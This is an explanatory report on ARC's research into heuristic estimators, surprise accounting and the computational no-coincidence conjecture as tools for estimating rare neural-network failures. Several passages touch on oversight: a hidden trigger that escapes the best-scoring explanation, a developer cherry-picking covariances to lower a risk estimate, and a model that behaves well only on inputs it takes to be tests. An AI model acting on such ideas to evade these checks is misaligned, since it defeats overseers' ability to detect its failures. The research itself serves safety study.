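### Errors that G cannot predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues propose a further property, that G should not be able to predict its own errors. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. For ordinary averages this follows from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. The version for G is

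G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π is a set of explanations and Π′ is some part of that set. In the square-root example, G's estimate after seeing only the digit of √101 is 90.5. If G then estimates what its own estimate will be after it also gets the digit of √102, the result should again be 90.5, even though the later estimate turns out to be 90. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that G's errors about Y are also uncorrelated, by G's own lights, with its estimates of other quantities. If they were correlated, G could use those estimates to improve its estimate of Y.

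These conditions are hard to use in the search for an estimator. A programmer could satisfy the equation by making G recognize expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return G(Y | Π′) without any reasoning. The conditions are also about G's estimates of its own output, so they don't determine what G should return for any simple quantity.

The researchers therefore tried a more concrete condition, called accuracy. In its simplest form, it requires G's errors to average to zero over a stated distribution of problems. They tested it on the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The calculation is infeasible for large grids.

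Different presumptions of independence give different estimates. Ignoring the rule about columns gives 10.5 for this grid, ignoring the rule about rows gives 12, and ignoring both gives 12.5. A natural way to combine these is 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08, which is very close to the true value. However, the researchers know of no natural distribution of grids on which this formula's errors average zero. Linear regression does give a combination that is accurate on average, but it can return a negative number for a 3 × 3 grid with a single 1 and eight 0s, whose permanent can't be negative. Requiring accuracy on average would therefore exclude a sensible method while allowing a worse one. In another problem the researchers studied, even calculating the regression was intractable. They also saw no principled way to choose the distribution of problems, and they gave up on accuracy as a definition.

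As of October 2024, ARC had no satisfactory formal version of the principle. It wrote that linearity and respect for proofs had held up well but were not enough to make an estimator behave reasonably. By then it had moved most of its effort to modelling the distributions of values inside networks. That work can produce useful estimators without a general definition of G, but without that definition people have to judge each estimator by its results.

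### Choosing which explanations to present

A true explanation can make an estimate worse. In the square-root example, the digit of √101 happened to move the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the true sum of 78. Someone could also skew the estimate on purpose by giving G only some of the correct calculations. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher. The estimate rises to 109.5 if G gets only those nine calculations, and falls to 58.5 if it gets only the other eleven.

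The problem grows with the number of terms. The sum of a million random terms, each +1 or −1, is typically about 1,000 in size, but revealing only the +1s would push the estimate to about 500,000. Christiano, Neyman and Xu construct infinite sums whose true totals are finite. Even so, someone who chooses which terms to reveal can push the estimate as high or as low as they like, however many terms G has already seen.

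Letting two opponents take turns doesn't solve this. Suppose a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, with weights that shrink along the sum. One opponent reveals only the +2s and the other only the −1s. The +2s are rarer, so the ones revealed come later and have smaller weights, but they are large enough that the estimate still rises without limit while the true total stays finite. Proven bounds don't guarantee a stable answer either. In another of the paper's examples, the quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, but selected explanations can keep moving the estimate back and forth between these bounds.

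The paper's reply is that G's output is still a reasonable belief when nobody has selected the explanations to mislead. If somebody may have, the recipient has to consider how the explanations were chosen. For instance, if a seller searched for the strongest case and found only a weak one, that is evidence against the seller's claim. G can't take this into account because it gets no information about where the explanations came from.

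They also think the problem may be limited to badly behaved quantities such as these sums. For ordinary quantities, they hope some explanation is complete enough that later additions would barely change the estimate. The argument for twin primes seems to be this complete, since any explanation that greatly changed the predicted count would be a major discovery in number theory. They concede that if selected explanations could mislead G about every quantity, the project would be in doubt.

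A developer could be selective in the same way with a network. Suppose that in the earlier network a risk score is a · b + a · e, where e is a third unit that is an exact copy of a. Assuming the units are independent gives an estimated average score of 0.318. A developer who wants a low figure could include only the covariance between a and b, which lowers the estimate to 0.159. Including the covariance between a and e as well raises the estimate to 0.5, the true average. If the method has to track every pair of units, the developer can't leave out inconvenient covariances, but could still choose which relations among three or more units to include, because a large network has too many of them to track in full.

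## How does surprise accounting score an explanation?

G returns an estimate whatever explanations it gets, so people need some other way to tell whether an explanation is any good. Surprise accounting, which Jacob Hilton of ARC introduced in June 2024, asks how surprising a computation's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

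A lower total is better. ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Gross and colleagues had no common unit for length and tightness, but surprise accounting measures both of its terms in bits, so they can be added.

An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Heads on a fair coin has 1 bit, three heads in a row (probability 1/8) has 3, and something certain to happen has none. You can add the bits for independent events because their probabilities multiply.

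Surprise accounting scores an explanation by counting the coincidences it relies on. A reader suggested asking how many things have to be true of a circuit for the explanation to fit it. Hilton agreed that this was clearer, but said that a fact that follows from facts already counted does not increase the total. For example, once someone has explained the output of one part of a circuit, checking that output in a particular case adds no surprise.

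### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The circuit has eight inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 cases. Its top and bottom halves read the same eight inputs. In each half, four AND or OR gates feed two more, which feed one, and some of the wires have NOT gates on them. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE in all 256 cases.

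With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely in each case, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. There is no explanation to add further bits, so the total is 256.

The simplest useful observation is that the final gate is an OR, which adds 1 bit of surprise if AND and OR are equally likely. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each case now has log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise. That makes 106.25 bits for all 256 cases, and the total falls to 107.25 bits.

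The NOT gates also form a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate make one more pair, for 15 pairs in all. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both do or neither does. Each pair could have matched or differed, so the pattern adds 15 bits of surprise.

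Because of this pattern, the two signals in each of the first eight pairs are always opposite, so their correlation is −1. The signals then pass through pairs of corresponding gates. If one gate in a pair is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are also opposite. If both gates are the same kind, the correlation averages out to zero. Nobody has yet pointed out a pattern in the gates, so the calculation assumes that half the pairs match and half differ. The correlation then halves at each of the three layers of gates, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which now has a probability of 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits.

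The last observation is that each AND gate in the top half is paired with an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits, one for each pair. The signals in the two halves now stay opposite all the way through because of De Morgan's laws, such as NOT (A AND B) being the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B). One of the final gate's inputs is therefore always TRUE, and no surprise remains.

| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
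| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to describe and removes 15.08, so by itself it barely lowers the total. But the pattern of AND and OR gates is useless without it, because knowing that two gates are of opposite kinds doesn't help if the signals entering them have no known relation. Someone who noticed the AND and OR pattern first would raise the total to 8 + 106.25 = 114.25 bits. Together the two patterns take 22 bits to describe and remove 106.25. An automatic search that kept only changes that lowered the total could therefore reject the AND and OR pattern if it found that one first, even though it is part of the right explanation.

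### When to stop looking

To decide whether a better explanation might exist, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Picking one candidate out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of optimisation. Hilton made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it into the bottom half with De Morgan's laws, and joining the halves with an OR gate. A random circuit would have all 23 matching features with probability 2⁻²³, so the construction amounts to about 23 bits of optimisation. That equals the total surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation unless the random top half contains a pattern by chance.

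By contrast, the explanation that mentions only the final OR gate has a total surprise about 84 bits higher than the construction can account for. A coincidence of that size would happen about once in 2⁸⁴ tries, so there had to be more structure to find.

ARC has also applied this test to a trained network with ten weights, from its AlgZoo collection. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and reports which is smaller, with about one error in 13,000. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but they take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the possible inputs. ARC first rescales the network into an equivalent standard form, which is free because it would work for any weights, and then counts the checks:

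- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the other two regions, where the coefficients have to be almost equal and agree to about one part in 2¹¹

The explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so the total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation done in training, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC considers the network fully understood.

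But nobody measured how much optimisation took place. For trained networks in general, ARC offers only an upper bound, the number of bits in the weights. A network with a million 16-bit weights could have undergone up to 16 million bits of optimisation. The bound can still rule out some explanations. In a deep network, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, so checking them one by one would take far more bits than the weights contain.

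The test also applies to memorised facts. Suppose a network has learned 1,000 arbitrary questions, each with one of 16 possible answers. If it gets them all right, the surprise is 4,000 bits. An explanation that goes through the stored answers one at a time uses 4 bits for each, so the total is still 4,000. Training needed about 4,000 bits of optimisation to store these arbitrary answers, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the answers followed a rule that the network had learned, an explanation of how it applies the rule might need only a few hundred bits. ARC considers a lookup table good enough when no other explanation has a lower total.

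### How it differs from choosing a model

Statisticians use similar formulas to choose among models. The minimum description length principle favours the model that needs the fewest bits to state the model and then state the data with its help. The Bayesian information criterion, which ARC calls very similar to surprise accounting, is a shortcut for a comparable calculation. For a model with k adjustable constants fitted to n data points, it comes to

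(k/2) · log₂ n + log₂(1/L)

in bits, where L is the probability of the data according to the fitted model.

When a reader asked about minimum description length, Hilton replied that the basic idea is the same but the problem is different. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, minimum description length would replace the circuit with something much simpler, such as x₁ OR (NOT x₁), which reproduces the data perfectly but doesn't explain why the original circuit always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and counts bits for the coincidences inside it, not for describing the circuit. Explaining the original network is more useful for safety than finding a simpler model, because a simpler model that matches the network on every test could still differ from it on other inputs.

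### What determines the number of bits?

Another reader asked why noticing an OR gate adds only 1 bit of surprise. Hilton answered that this came from a somewhat arbitrary choice of reference class, the set of alternatives with which the circuit is compared. The example implicitly uses random circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire into a gate has a NOT half the time. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely instead, the final OR gate would add 4 bits, and so would each of the seven mirrored pairs. The total for the full explanation would then be 4 + 28 + 15 = 47 bits instead of 23.

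This does little harm in the example, because the same reference class would also put the optimisation at 47 bits. It is harder to choose what to compare a trained network with. The alternatives could be networks with random weights or networks trained on different data, and the same explanation would get a different score in each case. Hilton called this arbitrariness an obstacle to formalising surprise accounting. ARC wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or use subjective ones that match no precise distribution, but in 2024 Hilton said the core issue was unresolved. The accuracy condition that Christiano and colleagues abandoned had a similar weakness.

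The score also depends on the number of cases. ARC added up the surprise over all 256 inputs, but a network whose inputs are ordinary decimal numbers has no obvious number of cases to count. If someone scored the circuit on only 50 cases, the explanation that mentions only the final OR gate would total 1 + 50 × 0.415, or about 21.8 bits, less than the complete explanation's 23. With 54 or more cases, the complete explanation has the lower total. More evidence can reasonably justify a more detailed explanation, but for a network somebody has to decide how much evidence to count.

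The bits of an explanation also have no settled meaning. They could measure the explanation's length when written out, or how much it changes the probabilities that G would otherwise assign. For the circuit, both measures give the same number of bits if the explanation only has to record the answers to a fixed list of questions. An explanation written from scratch would also have to state which of the 15 gates is the OR, which takes almost 4 more bits.

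The score also depends on what is built into G. If G had a switch that made it return the true answer, a 1-bit explanation, "turn on the switch", would account for any behaviour. To rule this out, someone has to specify what information G can use or add a penalty to the score for the computation G does.

### Directing the explanation towards rare failures

The formula needs a known behaviour to explain. Anyone can check all 256 cases of the circuit, but the important claims about an AI system, such as that it never deletes files without permission, are usually ones nobody has been able to check. When a reader asked where the behaviour to be scored would come from, Hilton suggested starting with something that sampling can establish, such as a failure rate below one in a million. People would look for the best explanation of that fact and then use it to estimate how likely failure is. In the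 circuit example, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best one for the weaker fact that the output is TRUE in at least 99% of cases, and it shows that the output is TRUE in every case.

This works when the same structure explains both the ordinary behaviour and the rare cases, but it may not work when a hidden trigger causes the rare cases. Suppose a trigger makes a network fail on one input in a billion, and people score explanations on a million random inputs. There is a 99.9% chance that none of those inputs contains the trigger. Describing the trigger would then add bits and remove no surprise, so the best-scoring explanation would leave it out. Even a billion inputs that include one failure carry only about 31 bits of surprise for someone who already expects failures at the right rate, so a description of the trigger that takes more bits than that would make the total worse.

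Hilton's other suggestion resembles fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrower task. People would first find the best explanation of the network's average loss, the error score that training reduces. Almost everything a network does affects its loss, so this should produce a rich explanation of its general behaviour. They would then adjust the explanation using an objective that focuses on the relevant tail of the distribution. Hilton added that ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting for this purpose.

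Results from small language models show why the tail needs separate attention. According to Hilton, in *Low probability estimation*, a bell curve fitted to the models' output scores did not capture the tails, which determine how often rare outputs occur. ARC judged its estimates in these experiments by the Itakura–Saito loss, which suits very small probabilities. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

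p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Suppose p is one in a million. An estimate of two in a million has a loss of 0.19, while an estimate of one in a billion has a loss of 992. Squared error would rate the two estimates almost equally because all three probabilities are close to zero. But calculating this loss requires knowing p, so it can't directly guide a search for a failure nobody has observed.

ARC calls the broader problem capacity allocation. In its 2024 overview, ARC expected that explaining all of a model's behaviour well would be too hard, and wanted an objective that rewards the quality of an explanation only where it bears on a possible catastrophe. One idea was to attach a catastrophe detector to the network, treat the two as a single computation, and explain why the detector almost always outputs 0. The search for an explanation could then ignore any part of the network that doesn't affect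 this output. But it would need a way to trace back through the detector to find which parts matter, and at the start of 2025 ARC had not worked out a method.

Without such a method, a search for better explanations could waste computing time on ideas the network never learned. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity might score better, but the search would have to rediscover Newton's theory to find it. That could take more computing time than training the network did, and it wouldn't help anyone find a hidden failure.

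In 2026 Christiano argued that ARC no longer needs anything like capacity allocation to explain a network's own computation. ARC now plans to build one explanation during training, roughly as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. It would leave out unstructured details, which G would handle by using more computing time on a question. A very specific question might need some extra explanation, about as long as the question. Christiano concedes that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious. ARC would no longer have to decide in advance which behaviours matter, but it would have to capture all the structure in networks that may have a trillion weights. It would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to include, since a network's performance depends on its data as well as its weights.

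### The score's role since 2025

ARC originally meant to use surprise accounting as a training objective. It would set up a general form of explanation with many adjustable constants, then tune them by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to minimise the total surprise. It would do this while the network itself was training, so that the explanation could take account of how the network had been optimised, including any backdoors.

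Since 2025, ARC has mainly judged an estimate by whether it matches the accuracy of sampling. ARC still counts a network as fully understood only when the total surprise is as low as the amount of optimisation behind the network, but it generally considers this harder to achieve and focuses on it less. The newer test is easier to work with because an estimate's error doesn't depend on a reference class or on how anyone counts coincidences, and it is more relevant to estimating rare failures. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano likewise judges explanations by how closely their predictions agree with experiment, given the computing time spent.

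If explanations were scored only on accuracy, an explanation could simply state the network's average output, and G could repeat it with no error. Under surprise accounting, writing the answer to 20 binary digits would add about 20 bits to the total, so the trick would gain little. ARC had to change the matching sampling principle to rule it out. An estimate for a single network can also be accurate by luck, so ARC averages the error over many networks.

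Counting bits may still be useful for finding explanations. ARC's best guess in 2026 was that certain kinds of compression are the best way to communicate a network's structure. This idea draws on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string.

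## Does every surprising regularity have an explanation?

An explanation can correct a mistake by a heuristic estimator G only if the explanation exists. Suppose G estimates that a network fails once in a billion requests, but the network really fails once in a thousand. If the extra failures have no explanation, or only one too long to write down, G will stay wrong however hard people search. ARC's research therefore relies on a general belief about mathematics, that any sufficiently surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation.

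### Where the belief comes from

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) states the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. He uses it to explain why mathematicians believe that the digits of π are evenly distributed. If 3s made up 11% of the digits, there would have to be a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. Computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without any sign of such a bias.

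Some apparent coincidences turn out to have explanations. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, which is less than a trillionth away from a whole number. An arbitrary number has about one chance in a trillion of being that close. Number theory explains this by expressing the number as a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny.

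An argument can explain a regularity without proving it. Physicists predicted that a random path on a square grid that never visits the same point twice will be about n^(3/4) from its starting point after n steps. Their arguments included steps that mathematicians consider invalid, but the prediction agrees with experiments. Mathematicians later derived the same answer from a plausible symmetry assumption.

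Christiano also cites the many computational experiments people have run, such as simulating billiard balls, testing a search algorithm on random logic puzzles, or counting primes among random numbers. People's first predictions are often wrong, and they might expect an algorithm to work 1% of the time when it works 99% of the time. Christiano says that in essentially every case they eventually understood the process well enough for their calculations to match the results. Neural networks are the exception so far, since nobody can calculate from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve a certain kind of maths problem. Christiano thinks that networks differ from other computations only in being more complex, and that their behaviour very likely has explanations. He thinks it less than 50% likely that these can be found without much more difficulty than training the networks.

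This record is less reassuring than it looks, because mathematicians and physicists choose what to study. Gowers limits the principle to "natural" statements, roughly those that need few arbitrary constants, and a trained network consists of millions of such constants.

ARC replaces naturalness with a count of the bits needed to specify a coincidence. Hilton gives the example of a 1-in-100 coincidence that takes 10 bits to specify. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so about ten such coincidences should occur by chance, and they need no reason. As in surprise accounting, a coincidence needs a reason only if its probability is much smaller than one over the number of possibilities.

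### A precise version about circuits

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a precise version in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, as a NOT gate does but an AND gate doesn't. A reversible circuit on 3n bits therefore shuffles the 2³ⁿ possible strings, never mapping two to the same output.

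Neyman suggests making a random circuit by stacking n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three randomly assigned bits and applies one of the 40,320 possible reversible operations to them. The rare property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 20, the circuit works on 60 bits, and about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings as though at random, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance (2⁻²⁰) of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros. We should therefore expect about a million such inputs, or 2ⁿ in general. Writing N for 2ⁿ, the chance that there are none is

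(1 − 1/N)^(N²) ≈ e^(−N).

For n = 20, this probability is one in a number with about 455,000 digits. The number of different circuits the recipe can produce has fewer than 70,000 digits, so we should not expect any of them to have the property by chance.

But some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. This circuit has an obvious structure, and the conjecture is that there is always some structure that a short explanation can convey. More exactly, there is a program V, called a verifier, that takes a circuit C and an explanation π and either accepts or rejects. It has to meet two conditions:

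- For every circuit C with the rare property, there is some π that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V's running time and the length of π can't grow faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. That rules out trying every input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially.

ARC discarded several simpler versions. The first used ordinary circuits with one output and required an explanation whenever the output was always 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so a constant output is no coincidence. V could also succeed without any explanation by testing a few random inputs.

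The discussion under Neyman's post describes another version, about networks of points in three groups with random links between the groups. With 10,000 points in each group and a 1% chance of each link, there should be about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. ARC asked whether a much larger number, such as well over ten million, always has an explanation that V can check in time proportional to the number of links. ARC proved that it does, but found the reason uninteresting and concluded that the setting was too simple.

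There is less evidence for reversible circuits. Neyman reports that ARC generated small random circuits with the rare property and could see immediately why each had it. Nobody knows whether this holds for larger circuits.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

Unlike a proof checker, which must never accept a false statement, V can accept some circuits that lack the rare property, and Neyman gives an example in which it has to. Take a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Among inputs that end in n zeros, the scrambled part has only 2ⁿ possible values, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. On average one of them does, and the chance that none does is about 37% (1/e).

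V has to accept that 37%. But the only thing anyone can point out about these circuits is that they leave the first n bits unchanged, which is also true of the other 63%, so V will accept those too. This hardly affects the second condition, because random circuits almost never leave n bits unchanged.

If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, V would be a proof checker, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP = coNP is false.

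The connection comes from a way of turning any puzzle into a reversible circuit. Split the 3n bits into three equal parts, x, y and z. The circuit leaves everything alone if x is a solution to the puzzle, and flips every bit of z if it isn't. An input whose z is all zeros keeps those zeros only when x is a solution. The circuit therefore has the rare property exactly when the puzzle has no solution. (A footnote in Neyman's post has this the wrong way round.)

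If the verifier V is allowed some mistakes, it doesn't have to solve the puzzle. A circuit built this way never changes x or y, so it looks very different from a random circuit, and V can accept it whether or not the puzzle has a solution. V could also accept any circuit whose mix of gates is too unusual. V only has to detect structure that might produce the rare property, which is much easier than determining whether the circuit has that property.

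This leniency also means that we could learn little about explanations even if the conjecture is true. Neyman concedes that the π that V accepts might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. He thinks unsatisfying reasons are more likely to make the conjecture true than false.

### What random networks do

We can call a network's behaviour surprising only if we know how a network without structure would behave. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when a random network acts like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They studied very wide MLPs with normally distributed weights, scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer.

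Consider the correlation between the values that two different inputs produce at the same unit, over random choices of the weights. In a very wide network, the correlation at one layer determines the correlation at the next. If it starts at 0, the next correlation is

(average of φ(z))² / (average of φ(z)²),

where φ is the activation function, the simple function applied to each unit, and z comes from the standard bell curve. This is 0 only if φ averages to 0. The ReLU averages 0.399 and its square averages 0.5, so two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 one layer later. Subtracting 0.399 from the ReLU removes this effect. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the general case gives:

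| Activation function | Start | 1 layer later | 2 layers later | 3 layers later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 0.399 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With the ordinary ReLU, the correlation rises towards 1, so a deep network gives nearly the same output for every input, whereas with the shifted ReLU it falls towards 0. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation falls exponentially with depth exactly when φ is nonlinear and averages to 0, as long as neither input is a multiple of the other. The S-shaped function tanh meets these conditions because its positive and negative halves cancel. GeLU, a smoother version of the ReLU, has to be shifted to meet them.

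The condition matters because the conjecture needs a property that would be a real coincidence. Suppose the property is that no input makes all of a network's outputs negative. In a deep network of ordinary ReLUs, the result is nearly the same for every input, so this would be unremarkable. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore restate the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Their property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. They take no position on whether the new conjecture is true.

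As stated, though, the property doesn't seem to be rare. If the outputs are independent, each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output. The expected number of such inputs is therefore one, and about 37% of random networks have none, which gives them the property. V can't accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. An easy fix seems to be to require only the first half of the outputs to be negative. The expected number of such inputs would then be 2^(n/2), and having none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

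The outputs are also only approximately independent, which is a harder problem. For random reversible circuits, the dependence between outputs is exponentially small. For networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show only that it shrinks polynomially as the network gets wider, and they say that making it as small as in the circuits may require exponentially wide networks. Their result also relies on an approximation that ignores some smaller effects of finite width.

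ARC wants to use random networks as a baseline in a similar way. If an estimate that works for random networks is wrong by many standard deviations for a trained network, ARC concludes that training gave that network some structure.

### Reasons to doubt it

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, as ARC acknowledges. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) also suggests this. The paper shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself, because anyone with a verifier that rejects 99% of the random circuits lacking the property could build one that rejects 99.9%, or any other share below 100%. That sounds close to NP = coNP, but the verifier's running time and the length of the explanations may grow enormously as the share rises. Hilton replied that the stronger version seemed plausible if it allowed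 for that growth, and that he saw no clear reason to believe the extra assumption.

A critic in the discussion under Neyman's post objected that most truths about computations have no explanation shorter than checking them. Some patterns in mathematics also hold for an extremely long time before they fail, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC replies that a reason can be much shorter than a proof, and that the principle covers only facts too surprising to be luck. If an arbitrarily chosen program runs for 15,000 steps without stopping, there needn't be a reason. This reply answers the critic's typical cases but doesn't show that every extreme coincidence has a short reason.

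The Hadamard conjecture is a more specific challenge. It concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that such a grid exists for every size divisible by 4. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of such 100 × 100 grids is one divided by a number with about 2,400 digits. Yet such grids exist, and algebraic constructions explain this size and many others. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to hold for all sizes, but as of early 2025 ARC's researchers had found no simple argument for it. If the no-coincidence principle is right, either the Hadamard conjecture is false or there is an explanation they missed.

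Someone could also build a circuit with the rare property and then use cryptography to scramble it until nobody else could see why it has the property. This wouldn't refute Neyman's conjecture, because the builder could give the original circuit and the scrambling steps as an explanation. The conjecture requires only that an explanation exists, so people might still be unable to find one for a trained network. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether two quite different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour and be infeasible to tell apart. If so, an explanation of the behaviour might not reveal which mechanism produced it.

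### Regularities that come from data

Some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training data. The full reason involves an American election, and nobody could derive it from the weights. ARC answers that the explanation should simply include such facts, as the network does.

It is hard to decide which facts an explanation can leave unexplained. If it can treat the link between "Barack" and "Obama" as a brute fact, then it seems it can also treat "the model behaves well in tests when asked to" as one. Such an explanation would be useless for safety, because the model might behave well only on inputs it classifies as tests. The explanation has to break the second fact down further while leaving the first unexplained.

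ARC treats facts about the world differently from facts about the model. No analysis of a network's weights could determine how often people ask for help with homework, so somebody has to measure it. ARC accepts sampling for such facts because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool a model's developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. The distinction is reasonable for homework requests, but it is hard to apply to a network's weights, which mix facts about the world with methods for using them. ARC had spent little time on this problem.

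### Could anything count against the principle?

ARC holds that when a heuristic argument gives a wrong answer, a better argument would explain the failure. A critic could reply that this makes the principle impossible to refute, because any unexplained coincidence might have an explanation that nobody has found yet.

The word "explanation" can also be defined too broadly. Suppose only one in 2⁴⁰ possible networks of some size has a certain property. Anyone could specify a network with the property by its position in a list of all the networks that have it, which takes about 40 bits fewer than writing out its weights. Every surprising property allows a shorter description of this kind. But using the description would mean going through an impossibly long list, and the description wouldn't show why the network has the property.

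ARC discusses a similar case, AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. That is a very short description, but predicting AlphaZero's play from it would require repeating the training. ARC tentatively suggests adding a series of longer programs that take less and less time to run.

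Neyman's conjecture guards against this kind of stretching by limiting V's running time and requiring V to reject nearly all random circuits. It is still very hard to test. No single circuit can refute it, because the limits describe how time and length grow as circuits get larger. A refutation would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. If the conjecture is true, Neyman expects it to be unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some huge circuit has the property by luck. He thinks people might still find a specific V that probably works.

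As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. AI systems have helped settle other recent conjectures in the field. For example, *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) refutes one with a proof whose core idea came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but that refutation didn't require separating NP from coNP.

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and by early 2025 had not worked on it directly for some time, although ARC's confidence in its agenda depends partly on the conjecture. ARC's more practical test is whether it can find structure in simple computations and use that structure to correct an estimate. In 2026 ARC had no non-trivial example that it fully understood, and said that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

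## What does it mean to match sampling, and where has it been done?

According to the no-coincidence principle, surprising behaviour has an explanation. The matching sampling principle adds a standard of accuracy: an estimate based on that explanation should be at least as accurate as sampling would be in the same computing time. ARC has met this standard for several kinds of random computation, most importantly for wide MLPs with random weights.

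### The principle in symbols

Let M_θ be a network with weights θ that takes n random bits x as input and outputs a number. Random bits can stand in for more structured inputs, because the first part of M_θ can be a generator that turns them into, say, pictures of animals. The last part can be a catastrophe detector. E denotes an average and Var a variance.

A tolerance ε sets the amount of computation. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² · Var[M_θ(x)]. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and the estimate is typically off by a hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

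In its first version of the principle, ARC conjectured that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, that meet three conditions for every ε:

- G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

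The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. ARC thinks this is long enough because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its own size.

This version has a loophole. If π just states the network's average output, G can repeat it and meet the conditions on time, error and length without explaining anything.

ARC's repair gives the network a second input c, called the context, and asks for the average output in a context that nobody knew when writing π:

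E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

For example, c might be a customer's account history and x the customer's request. If c has 40 bits, there are about a trillion contexts. An explanation the size of a network with a million weights can't store an answer for each one, so it has to convey something about how the network works.

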